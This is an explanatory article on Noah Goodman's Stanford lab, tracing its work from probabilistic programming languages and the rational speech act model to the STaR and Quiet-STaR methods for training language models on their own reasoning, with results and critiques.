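# Noah Goodman's Stanford group: STaR, Quiet-STaR and language models that learn from their own reasoning

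## Noah Goodman's lab and its models of human reasoning, 2005–2021

Noah Goodman is a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, where he holds posts in psychology and computer science and runs the Computation and Cognition Lab. For most of its history, the lab built mathematical models of how people reason, learn and use language. In 2022 the group published STaR, a method for training a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) on its own written reasoning when that reasoning leads to the right answer. Quiet-STaR extended the idea to ordinary text in 2024. Commentators have compared both methods with the training of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

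Goodman earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Texas at Austin in 2003, according to the *Curriculum Vitae of Noah D. Goodman*, and spent a year as a lecturer before going to MIT as a postdoctoral researcher. He entered cognitive science with that move in 2005, according to LawZero's short biography, *Noah Goodman*. Stanford's psychology department hired him in 2010. His courtesy appointment in computer science there became a full appointment in 2017.

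Computational cognitive science tries to explain mental abilities by describing computations that would produce them. Its theories must be precise enough to run, so that experimenters can compare the results with people's answers. A verbal theory, such as the idea that people use context to work out what a speaker means, is not precise enough for this. Goodman's branch of the field is Bayesian, which means it models people as holding beliefs with degrees of probability and revising them by Bayes's rule. Under this rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability (the prior) multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true (the likelihood). Researchers have modelled abilities including concept learning, word learning, causal learning and intuitive physics in this way, according to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science.

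### Thinking as inference over programs

The lab's central idea is that human knowledge resembles a computer program with chance built into it, and that thinking is probabilistic inference over such programs. *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, by Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, argues for this idea using the game of tug-of-war. If Tom beats Nick, and Nick then beats three other people, most of us conclude that Tom is strong, though we have seen him pull only once. If we learn that Nick was not trying in the first match, we become less confident that Tom is strong. We can reason the same way about new players or teams of eight. Models built from logical symbols handle new players and teams easily but have trouble with degrees of confidence. Probabilistic networks handle degrees of confidence but have trouble with new players and teams, because each network covers a fixed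 list of variables.

Church, a programming language that Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues presented in *Church* (2008), was meant to do both jobs. It adds random choices to the older language Lisp. The instruction `(flip 0.7)` returns "true" 70% of the time, so a program that contains it can give different results on different runs. The program thus defines a probability distribution over results, and it can describe how a situation comes about. For example, a program can choose at random whether rain fell and whether the sprinkler came on, either of which may have wet the grass.

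Church has an operation called `query` for reasoning backwards, for example from wet grass to rain. The simplest way to carry it out is guess and check. The computer runs the program, tests whether the result fits the evidence, and starts again if it does not. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum call this method naive but always reliable in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*. Suppose the program flips two fair coins and the evidence is that at least one landed heads. The check throws out tails–tails and leaves three equally likely outcomes, so the probability of two heads rises from 1/4 to 1/3, the same answer Bayes's rule gives.

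Guess and check is also slow. If only one run in a million fits the evidence, the computer needs about a million runs for each usable sample. Goodman and colleagues offered a faster approximate method, which starts from one run that fits and changes its random choices one at a time. They conceded that Church was still too inefficient for typical machine learning.

Under this theory of the mind, concepts are "stochastic functions", reusable pieces of program with randomness inside. Gerstenberg and Goodman (2012), in *Ping Pong in Church*, tested it on judgments about table tennis. In their program, which is a few lines long, each player has a fixed strength, drawn from a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. In any game a player has a 10% chance of being lazy and playing at half strength. A team's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, and the stronger team wins. Thirty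 people watched 20 small tournaments and rated one player in each. The program's predictions correlated with their average ratings at r = 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the median correlation with a single participant was 0.92.

One of the program's predictions failed. It rated a player slightly higher for beating an opponent who went on to beat others than for beating the same opponent three times, but participants on average made no such distinction. The experimenters had told participants about the fixed strengths and the 10% chance of a weak game, so the close fit is evidence about how people reason from such knowledge, and much weaker evidence about whether they would have arrived at it themselves. The fit also doesn't show which mental steps people take, because Church specifies which conclusions follow but not how a brain reaches them.

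Two later languages, WebPPL and Pyro, made the approach more practical. WebPPL, which Goodman and Stuhlmüller describe in *The Design and Implementation of Probabilistic Programming Languages*, is a small language embedded in JavaScript, so its programs run in a web browser. One of its several inference methods enumerates a program's possible runs and stores partial results for reuse. Pyro (Bingham, Chen and colleagues, 2018) added deep learning. A group at Uber AI Labs that included Goodman built it on Python and PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, so that it could use graphics processors and learn from large datasets. Its main method replaces most of the guessing with training. The user writes a second program, called a guide, and the computer adjusts the guide until its output approximates the right distribution. Pyro was somewhat slower than plain PyTorch. One training step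 took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 3.8 on a small test network, and 10.1 instead of 7.7 on a larger one.

### The rational speech act model

The Church paper pointed out that a `query` can sit inside another `query`, which allows a program to represent one agent reasoning about another. Conversation is a natural case. A listener who hears "some of the guests left" usually concludes that some stayed, because a speaker who knew that everyone had gone would have said "all". The philosopher Paul Grice had described such inferences in words. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, gave them a formula, now known as the rational speech act model, or RSA. *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) describes the basic version as three layers of inference:

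- A **literal listener** knows only what words mean, and divides belief equally among the objects that a word fits. If a word *w* fits |*w*| objects, each of them gets probability 1/|*w*|.
- A **speaker** has one object in mind and prefers words that would lead the literal listener to it. Among the words that are true of the object, the speaker picks each with probability proportional to 1/|*w*|.
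- A **pragmatic listener** hears the word and applies Bayes's rule, with the speaker's probabilities as the likelihood and the chance that anyone would mention each object as the prior.

Frank and Goodman derive the speaker's rule from a more general one in the supplement to their paper. There, the speaker chooses words in proportion to e^(αU), where U is the word's informativeness minus its cost and α measures how strongly the speaker favors the word with the highest U. The simpler rule follows when α is 1 and all words have the same cost.

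In a simple example, there are three objects, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and four words, "blue", "green", "square" and "circle". "Blue" and "square" each fit two objects, and the other two words fit one each. A literal listener who hears "blue" therefore assigns a probability of 1/2 to the blue square and 1/2 to the blue circle. The speaker's choices are as follows:

| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
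|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A speaker who means the blue circle says "blue" only a third of the time, because "circle" is a better word for it. With equal priors, the pragmatic listener who hears "blue" assigns a probability of (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6 to the blue square and 0.4 to the blue circle.

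Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people online, showed each a single set of three objects, and had them spread bets adding up to 100. One group bet on which word a speaker would use. A second group heard that the speaker had used an unknown word and bet on which object the speaker meant. These bets measured the priors, which were not equal. A third group heard a real word and bet on the object. The model's predictions correlated with the speakers' bets at r = 0.98 and with the listeners' bets at r = 0.99. Excluding cases where the model predicted exactly 0 or 100, the listener correlation was 0.87.

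Those numbers are weaker evidence for RSA than they appear. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, pointed out that in about a third of the original items the word fitted only one object, so no reasoning about the speaker was necessary. In about 40% more, such reasoning could not have determined which object was meant. Only about 17% had the structure of the blue square example. Sikos and colleagues then ran three experiments and compared RSA with a simpler model, a literal listener that also uses the prior. RSA fitted people's answers well, but no better than the simpler model did.

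Listeners may still reason about speakers. Sikos and colleagues also report data from a replication that used only the solvable kind of display, with a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. Only 12% of people expected a speaker to mention the green circle, yet 64% chose it on hearing "green". Given that prior, the literal listener model predicts 29% and RSA predicts 38%. When the word was "circle", most people chose the eye-catching blue circle, but 35% chose the green one, compared with predictions of 17% from the literal listener and 24% from RSA. In both cases, people chose the pragmatic answer more often than either model predicted. The case for RSA therefore depends more on displays like these, and on its later uses for phenomena such as figurative language, than on the 0.99 correlation.

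### Amortized inference

Church and RSA both treat each question as a new problem, but a person who has just worked something out presumably does not start from nothing when a related question comes up. Amortized inference means putting effort into some inferences so that later ones require little. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman developed algorithms of this kind for computers in *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (2013), and Gershman and Goodman looked for the same saving of effort in people in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2014).

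Their 146 participants saw a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general at the top had a 50% chance of defecting. Every other officer had a 70% chance if the immediate superior defected and a 30% chance if the superior stayed loyal. Participants answered an easier question, whether a middle-ranking officer had defected given what the two officers below had done, and a harder question about the general that included the easier one as a step. Their answers to the easier question helped to predict their answers to the harder one when the easier question came first (r = 0.28), but there was no significant relation when it came second (r = −0.11). In a second experiment, people answered the harder question relatively faster if they had already met the easier one.

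The correlation of 0.28 is modest, accounting for about 8% of the variation in answers. But the effect did depend on the order of the questions, as expected if people reuse earlier answers. People in these experiments reused a stored answer. In the machine learning version, a system learns from many past inferences to produce good answers directly, even to new questions. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman, 2016) applies this approach to probabilistic programs, and Pyro's trainable guides serve the same purpose.

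### The machine learning behind the later work

By 2021 the lab was regularly publishing on neural networks as well as psychology, and it next turned to language models. A **language model** is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Training on a large body of text adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. The model generates text by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating.

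Suppose a user wants a language model to answer the question "Ana has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7. How many are left?" A prompt with only the question is a zero-shot prompt, and one that puts a few worked examples before the question is a **few-shot prompt**. **Fine-tuning**, unlike prompting, changes the model's parameters by training an already trained model further on a chosen set of examples.

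The model may answer "29" at once, or it may first write "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 7 = 29". Writing out the steps before the answer is called **chain of thought**, and the steps are called the rationale. Large models tend to do better on multi-step problems when they write a rationale. But a model can write sensible steps and get its answer in some other way, so the rationale may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

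Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. It needs a **reward**, a number that scores each attempt. An outcome reward looks only at the final answer, for instance 1 for "29" and 0 for anything else, whatever the steps were. A **policy gradient** method then makes sampled outputs more probable in proportion to their reward. In its basic form, REINFORCE, the average change to the parameters θ follows

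E[ R(y) · ∇ log p(y | x) ]

where x is the question, y is the text that the model wrote, R(y) is its reward, and ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction in which to move θ to make that text more probable. If the model writes four answers and one is right, only that one has any effect, because the others are multiplied by zero. Researchers often subtract the average reward first, here 1/4. The right answer then counts for +3/4 and each wrong one for −1/4, so training also pushes the model away from its mistakes.

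Training a language model in this way resembles guess and check in Church, which also generates candidates and keeps those that pass a test. Unlike a Church program, which stays the same after each query, the language model changes as it is trained, and its next guesses should be better.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Goodman explained his interest in language models in an MIT talk, *Learning to Reason, Insights from Language Modeling* (2024). When he arrived at MIT as a postdoc, he said, researchers who wanted to understand language, mathematics or reasoning had essentially only the human mind to study. Vision researchers could compare species, but the nearest equivalent for high-level thought was comparing children with adults. Language models changed that because, whether or not they deserve to be called intelligent, they do things that he would until recently have considered defining features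 of high-level thought.

Goodman compared the situation to studying flight before there were aeroplanes. Someone who had only birds to study would learn a lot about feathers, and would then look for them on a jet. Studying both birds and jets makes it possible to separate principles that hold for anything that flies, such as lift, from accidents of evolution, such as feathers being made of keratin. Flapping falls in between. Goodman described it as a response to the need to take off at low speed, which aeroplanes do not face. He wants to sort the features of human reasoning in the same way.

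This was more a programme than a result, and Goodman told the audience that the talk would probably not fulfil it. He gave this account two years after STaR, so it is better evidence of how he sees the work as a whole than of what the group had in mind in 2022. He said that chain of thought had first caught his attention. A model that did better when it had room to write before answering reminded him of how people finish reflecting with better beliefs than they began with, and it was not obvious to him why a system trained to predict the next token should behave like that.

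## STaR, 2022: training a model on its own reasoning when the answer is right

By early 2022, researchers had two ways of getting a language model to write out its reasoning steps, and both had drawbacks. One was to fine-tune it on thousands of rationales. People had to write these, which was expensive, or a program had to produce them from templates, which worked only if someone already knew a general solution. The other was to put a few rationales in a prompt. This took little work, but it usually gave worse results than fine-tuning a model on questions and answers without rationales. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Google's LaMDA scored 55.6% when prompted with a few rationales. GPT-J, with less than a twentieth as many parameters, scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone.

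Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, reported this comparison and proposed that the model write the missing rationales itself. Goodman was one of the four authors, and the name stands for "Self-Taught Reasoner". *STaR* credited several precursors. In 2019, Rajani and colleagues had shown that training on human explanations could improve a model's answers. In 2021, Nye and colleagues had trained models to do arithmetic on "scratchpads", which are rationales in a fixed format. The loop was inspired by expert iteration, a 2017 reinforcement learning method in which an apprentice program plays against itself, learns from a slower expert's feedback, and then replaces the expert. STaR uses a fixed answer key as the expert.

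### The loop and the hint

STaR starts with a pretrained language model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples that include rationales. Each round goes as follows:

1. The model reads the worked examples and a new question, then writes a rationale and an answer. It does this for thousands of questions.
2. A program compares each answer with the known one. It keeps the attempt if they match and discards it if they don't. Nobody checks the rationale.
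3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the attempts that they kept.
4. The fine-tuned model writes the rationales for the next round.

Each round of training starts from the original model to avoid overfitting (learning the quirks of the training examples). The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. The method relies on the assumption that rationales leading to right answers are better, on the whole, than those leading to wrong ones.

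The loop eventually stalls because the model gets no training signal from the questions it fails. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added **rationalization**, in which the model tries each failed question again with the right answer marked, following worked examples. In one example, the question is "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?" and the options are a mouth, a grocery cart, a supermarket, a fruit basket and a fruit market, with "CORRECT" beside the grocery cart. The rationale given is that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and that the cart fits best. The model then writes a similar rationale for its own question. If the rationale ends in the right answer, it goes into the training set without the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

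### Why this approximates a policy gradient

STaR looks like ordinary fine-tuning, but it is close to the reinforcement learning described in the previous section. Let x be a question, y its known answer, and r̂ and ŷ the rationale and answer that the model writes. The reward 1(ŷ = y) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The expected total reward over the questions, and its gradient, are

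J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) ]

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r̂, ŷ | x) ]

This is REINFORCE with an outcome reward. A wrong answer earns zero, which has the same effect as discarding the attempt. A right answer contributes the gradient ∇ log p(r̂, ŷ | x), which moves the model in the same direction as fine-tuning on that text. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) accordingly writes this step as a standard supervised loss over the attempts that pass the filter.

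The match is only approximate. STaR takes the most probable token at each point instead of sampling, so it generates one attempt per question and explores little. It also takes many training steps on the same batch of attempts. It doesn't subtract an average reward, so it doesn't train the model away from its mistakes.

Without a hint, the model draws rationales from p(r | x), the distribution of rationales it would write for the question. Rationalization gives it the correct answer as a hint, so it draws from something like p(r | x, y), which favours rationales that fit both the question and the answer. Conditioning on the result makes an explanation easier to find, as it does with Church's `query`. Zelikman and colleagues suggested that rationalization might count as an "off-policy" estimate of the same objective, meaning one that learns from samples drawn from a different distribution,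 but they left the details to later work.

### Results on GPT-J

The experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, because its weights and training code were public. The simplest task was to add two numbers of up to five digits, working from right to left on a scratchpad and recording each carry. With only a few-shot prompt, GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round with rationalization raised that to 32%. After 16 rounds of STaR, accuracy across all lengths was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without rationales. Without rationalization, the STaR model generally did poorly on sums of each length until it was good at those one digit shorter.

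The other two tests used ordinary language. CommonsenseQA is multiple choice, with five options per question. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems that take two to eight steps to solve and have no answer options.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, few-shot, answers only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| GPT-J, few-shot, with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers | 60.0% | 5.8% |
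| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on answers | 73.0% | – |

The model trained with STaR scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, while GPT-3, which was 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. The difference is about six of the 1,221 test questions. But the STaR figure is the best result from a run that continued until accuracy levelled off, so it is probably a little too high.

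The benefit of rationalization also depended on whether the training text included the worked examples. The scores in the table come from runs that kept them. When the researchers left them out, STaR scored 60.9% without rationalization, hardly better than fine-tuning on answers, and 69.9% with it. So rationalization seems to have helped more on CommonsenseQA than the table suggests. On GSM8K it made almost no difference and supplied only 0.5% of the training data.

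The GSM8K scores are now of historical interest. In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen-3-4B, a smaller model than GPT-J, answered 85% of the test questions correctly before they applied STaR to it.

Zelikman and colleagues also tested whether STaR had improved the rationales. They took 50 CommonsenseQA questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR, and had 20 crowdworkers each rank three rationales for ten of the questions: one from few-shot prompting, one from STaR and one written by a person. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the few-shot one than the reverse (p = 0.039). They were also 74% more likely to prefer the STaR rationale to the human one. The researchers rightly warned against taking this as evidence of human-level reasoning. The human rationales came from a crowdsourced collection in which some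 entries were close to gibberish, and one sentence about rivers appeared more than 400 times.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

The filter checks only answers, so bad rationales get through. One CommonsenseQA question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs home. The model wrote: "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree." The answer is right, but the rationale doesn't support it. When training included some examples with the hint left in, the model apparently learned to copy the marked answer whatever its rationale had concluded. For a question about a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France, its rationale supported the airport, but it answered "train station", the marked option.

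The share of unsound rationales that STaR keeps depends on how easy the questions are to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the right answer on 30 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 70. With five options per question, 14 of the guesses are right by luck, so the filter keeps 44 rationales, of which 14 (32%) are unsound. With two options, 35 guesses are right, so the filter keeps 65 rationales, of which 35 (54%) are unsound. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged that yes-or-no questions confound STaR and called filtering out bad reasoning in such cases an open problem.

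An obvious alternative to rationalization is to let the model try each question several times at a higher temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random. This produced more right answers, but also more right answers reached through wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse than those trained without rationalization. On addition, the scratchpads degenerated into nonsense. STaR also needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin improving this way even on arithmetic.

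Goodman's group returned to the problem a year later. In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) built a tool called LogicGuide that restricts what a model can write. The model first translates the assumptions of a problem into formal logic. To draw each conclusion, it must then choose from a theorem prover's list of the inferences that are valid at that point. The model still writes its own rationale and chooses the direction of the argument, but it can't take an invalid formal step.

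They tested this on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic problems, some about invented creatures so that common sense doesn't help. LLaMA 13B, an open model from Meta, attempted 200 problems in each of two rounds of STaR. Plain STaR brought no meaningful improvement. With LogicGuide, training on every rationale that reached the right answer raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round. In some of those rationales, the model had reasoned validly for a few steps and then guessed. When the researchers kept only rationales whose formal steps proved the answer, accuracy reached 86%.

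I think of this as the cleanest evidence that the filter, and not the loop, was at fault.

 The model, the problems and the training procedure stayed the same, and only the standard for keeping a rationale changed.

The improvement also carried over to problems the model solved without the tool. Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to logic problems and tested it on ReClor, a set of questions from exams like the LSAT. The original model scored 52.5%. It scored 58.3% after training on solutions written without LogicGuide and 65% after training on solutions written with it. The main limit is that the prover only guarantees that conclusions follow from the model's formal version of the problem. It doesn't check whether that version is accurate, and many real questions have no obvious formal version.

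### When bad reasoning fades

*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which STaR gets rid of bad reasoning without any such help. In its simplest case, a problem takes two steps with two options each, and two wrong steps cancel out to give the right answer. If the model takes each step correctly 60% of the time, both steps are right in 36% of attempts and both are wrong in 16%. STaR keeps the 52% of attempts that reach the right answer, and 69% of those use correct reasoning. A model that learned to match these examples exactly would take each step correctly 69% of the time. The same calculation gives 84% after the second round and 96% after the third.

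In the general version of the theory, STaR improves a model that beats chance at every step, or at all but one. If the model is at chance on two or more steps, the theory predicts no progress. Chang and colleagues ran small experiments that roughly agreed. They retrained one of their models, GPT-2, from scratch so that it started slightly above chance, and it then reached near-perfect accuracy on tasks such as converting numbers to binary. This suggests that GPT-2's earlier failure was due more to its starting ability than to its size.

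The proof leaves out rationalization and assumes that each step depends only on the one before. Chang and colleagues show that if the last step can also depend on the question, as it can in real language models, unsound rationales may stay in the training set forever. This would fit the PrOntoQA result, since a model can guess "true" or "false" from the question whatever its rationale contains.

### Using the wrong answers

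STaR discards every failed attempt that rationalization can't correct. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used those attempts to train a second model, a verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. At test time the first model writes many solutions and the verifier picks one. On mathematics and programming problems, this improved accuracy by 4% to 17% over earlier methods.

Yeom and colleagues argue that discarding failures also makes a model overconfident, because it trains on no examples of failure. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Their evidence that STaR causes overconfidence is mixed. On MATH, a set of competition problems, calibration error rose from 0.093 to 0.273 for Qwen-3-4B, but across the six models tested it rose in three and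 fell slightly in three. On GSM8K, Qwen-3-4B's calibration error fell from 0.364 to 0.099.

To address this, they still train the model on correct solutions, but also train it to judge all its solutions, right and wrong, by answering "yes" or "no" to whether the answer is correct. On MATH, this gave lower calibration error than STaR in the four larger models and higher in the two smallest.

### Learning to ask questions

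STaR needs an answer key, and many useful tasks don't have one. If someone asks for a pasta recipe, the best reply depends on whether they are vegetarian, what they like and how much time they have. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), also from Goodman's group, adapted the loop to teach a model to ask about such things.

The setup has three models. A Questioner (Mistral 7B) receives a task and can ask questions. A Roleplayer (Mixtral) answers them as an invented person. An Oracle (GPT-4) is given the person's description and writes an ideal response, which the Questioner never sees. Pairing everyday tasks with invented people gave 25,500 combinations. For each training pair, the Questioner held ten conversations of up to three turns. The researchers kept the conversation after which the original Mistral model gave the Oracle's response the highest probability. This favored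 questions whose answers helped predict the ideal response. They then fine-tuned the original model on the selected conversations and repeated the process.

After two rounds, GPT-4 rated the trained model's responses above the original model's on 72% of tasks. Training on the questions alone made the model worse, because it lost the ability to answer and only asked more questions. Andukuri and colleagues prevented this by also training it on its own final responses. Training it on the Oracle's responses instead taught it to make up facts about the person, because those responses contained facts that had never come up in conversation.

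No real users took part, and GPT-4 invented the people, wrote the ideal responses and judged the results. But GPT-4 may not be essential as the Oracle, since the win rate was 65% when Llama 3 8B filled all three roles and 66% when GPT-4 was the Oracle.

### Later forms of rationalization

Reinforcement learning on reasoning has the same problem that led to rationalization. Many current methods, such as GRPO, subtract the average reward for several attempts at a question from each attempt's reward, so if every attempt fails, the model learns nothing about how to solve it. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) examined this on a graph-search task. When the model never succeeded at the start, more elaborate reward schemes failed, but adding easy problems enabled it to learn. GPT-J had similarly learned addition by progressing from short sums to long ones.

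Another way to start training is to show the model the answer. In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) have the model explain a known answer, then use the explanation as a positive example in reinforcement learning. They argue that a good example must be fairly probable under the current model and must also make the right answer more likely. An expert's solution may be too improbable because the model is unlikely to write that way, while the model's own failed attempts tend not to make the right answer more likely. An explanation the model writes with the answer in view can meet both conditions. They report better results with these explanations than with expert solutions, including on the hardest level of MATH.

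*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) gives the hint, in this case the full solution, to a copy of the model. The original model writes its attempt without help, and the copy then reads that attempt alongside the solution. At each token, training moves the original model's probabilities toward the copy's. This provides feedback on every token, whereas STaR provides one signal for the whole attempt.

Later tests cast doubt on how much the solution helps. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues found in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) that the copy's probabilities were nearly the same with or without the solution. More of the gain came from running the copy in "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length, while the model being trained had that mode off. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) calls this pattern "reasoning arbitrage". In *Diagnosing On-Policy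 Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), showing the copy a solution to an unrelated problem worked better than showing it the correct final answer.

Adhinarta and colleagues also tested a related method, in which the copy sees a successful attempt at the problem and any error messages. On new programming problems, it lowered the accuracy of all three models they trained by 0.5 to 9.9 points, while GRPO raised it by 2.6 to 4.9. These findings don't apply directly to STaR, which has the hinted model write a whole rationale and then checks whether it reaches the correct answer, because self-distillation doesn't check the text it trains on in this way.

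*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps STaR's answer check. On hard problems, it guides the model with an outside rationale and learns from a guided attempt only if it reaches the right answer. In a simulation, GRPO stayed at 0% on the hard problems, while the guided method reached 99.5% after accepting an average of 7.4 guided attempts per run. So few were enough because the simulation reused the same difficult decisions across problems, which real problems may not do.

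## Why thinking in steps helps, and Quiet-STaR, 2023–2024

STaR depends on written steps improving a model's answers, even though the steps contain no new data about the world. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) looked for an explanation in the structure of the training data.

Suppose someone asks a model about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but pages about countries rarely describe the climate of the capital. A model trained on this text learns both facts well but gets few examples that connect France directly to the climate of Paris. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can use both facts. Prystawski and colleagues call such data local, meaning that things that strongly affect one another tend to appear together. They suggest that human experience is local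 too, because we see and hear only what is near us in time and space.

### An experiment with local data

To test the idea, they generated random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, in which the value of one variable changes the probabilities of the variables it points to. For each of ten networks, they trained a small language model from scratch on a million samples written as text, with lines such as "X42=1". There were three kinds of training data:

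- **Local:** each sample showed one variable and its near neighbours in the network, with some of them missing at random.
- **Fully observed:** each sample showed almost all the variables.
- **Wrongly local:** each sample showed a small cluster, but the clusters came from the map of a different network, so variables that appeared together often had little influence on each other.

In all three conditions, the researchers kept 25 pairs of variables apart, so that no training sample contained both members of a pair. The members had no direct link but carried a lot of information about each other. At test time, the model was given the value of one member and had to give a probability for the other. It either answered at once or first generated other variables it chose, until it reached the target. When it generated other variables first, the researchers averaged the probabilities from ten runs.

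Generating intermediate variables made the estimates much more accurate when the training data were local, but made little difference when the data were fully observed. When the data were local in the wrong way, the model had not learned reliable links to chain together. Generating irrelevant variables didn't help either, which counts against the idea that extra tokens help merely by giving a model more time to compute. When two variables had often appeared together in local training data, the direct estimate was already almost perfect.

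Local data also made learning faster. A model trained on local data and allowed to take steps was accurate after about 120 million tokens. A model trained on all the data, including the pairs that never appeared together in the other models' training data, needed more than three times as much training to do as well by answering directly.

Prystawski and colleagues also proved a theorem for a simpler case, a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. The learner sees only neighbouring pairs. The theorem assumes an ideal learner q that minimises

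R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q)

where p is the distribution of the training data, u is the uniform distribution over all possible sequences, and H is cross-entropy, which measures how badly q predicts samples from the other distribution. The second term pulls the learner toward even odds, and nothing opposes that pull for variables it never saw together. The theorem states that, for any two variables that are not neighbours, estimating through the variables between them gives a lower bias than estimating directly.

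For example, in a chain A → B → C, each variable might have a 90% chance of matching the one before. If A is 1, the true probability that C is 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The learner never saw A with C, so its direct estimate is 0.5. For neighbouring variables, its estimate of the chance of a match is between 0.5 and the true 0.9, say 0.8. Going through B gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is still too low but much closer.

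For pairs they had never seen together, the trained models tended toward the target's overall frequency instead of this ideal learner's even odds, and the theorem doesn't explain why. The researchers also selected networks with strong long-range influences, because steps help little where those influences are weak. The study therefore establishes one reason why steps can help, but it doesn't measure how much of the benefit on real text comes from it.

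### How Quiet-STaR works

Ordinary text leaves out much of the reasoning behind it, such as the steps that a proof skips. STaR could not learn from such text because it needs questions with known answers. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), again including Goodman, used the text itself in place of known answers. The model writes short hidden rationales, called thoughts, and training favours those that make the following words easier to predict. They point out that a perfect predictor would gain nothing from this, but real models do benefit from intermediate steps. They cite the locality study as one explanation.

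Quiet-STaR has three stages, which the researchers call think, talk and learn. In the first, the model writes a thought after every token of a passage. Generating 12-token thoughts one token at a time would be very slow, taking 3,072 runs of the network for each 256-token training passage. But a single run predicts a next token at every position in the passage, so the researchers sample one token at each position, then run the network again to extend all the thoughts together.

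A language model of this kind uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens, and an attention mask sets which ones are available to each token. To keep the thoughts separate, the mask limits each token in a thought to the passage up to the point where the thought began and the earlier tokens of the same thought. Each run of the model then adds one token to all 256 thoughts, so about 12 runs finish them. Two special tokens mark where a thought starts and ends. Both began with the model's internal representation of a long dash, which writers often use for a pause, and training then adjusted them.

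In the second stage, the model predicts the following text both with and without the thought, and a small added network, the mixing head, sets the weight of each prediction. The mixing head is necessary because the thoughts would make the predictions worse at first. When the researchers removed it and kept only the predictions made after thoughts, the model soon learned to ignore the thoughts.

The third stage rewards useful thoughts. The model samples several thoughts at the same point in the text, and the reward for thought j is

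r_j = log p_j(true continuation) − log p̄(true continuation)

where p_j is the mixed probability with that thought and p̄ is the average of these probabilities over all the thoughts sampled there. If two thoughts give the true continuation probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, the average is 0.20. The rewards are ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.69. REINFORCE then makes the first thought more probable. The researchers dropped negative rewards because this made training more stable, though they noted that it might introduce some bias. The second thought therefore has no effect, like a failed attempt in STaR.

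The continuation can be several tokens long, since a thought may help predict the general meaning of the text without determining the next word. With 12-token thoughts, predicting more than one token ahead raised accuracy by 3.1 points on CommonsenseQA but only 0.3 points on GSM8K.

### Results and limits

Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages. In a separate run they used C4, a collection of general web text. They tested the model zero-shot, without fine-tuning, on the two language benchmarks from the STaR paper. The model answered directly, with only its hidden thoughts to help.

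| Test | Mistral 7B | Quiet-STaR on OpenWebMath | Quiet-STaR on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.9% | 10.9% | 8.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.3% | 47.2% | 42.6% |

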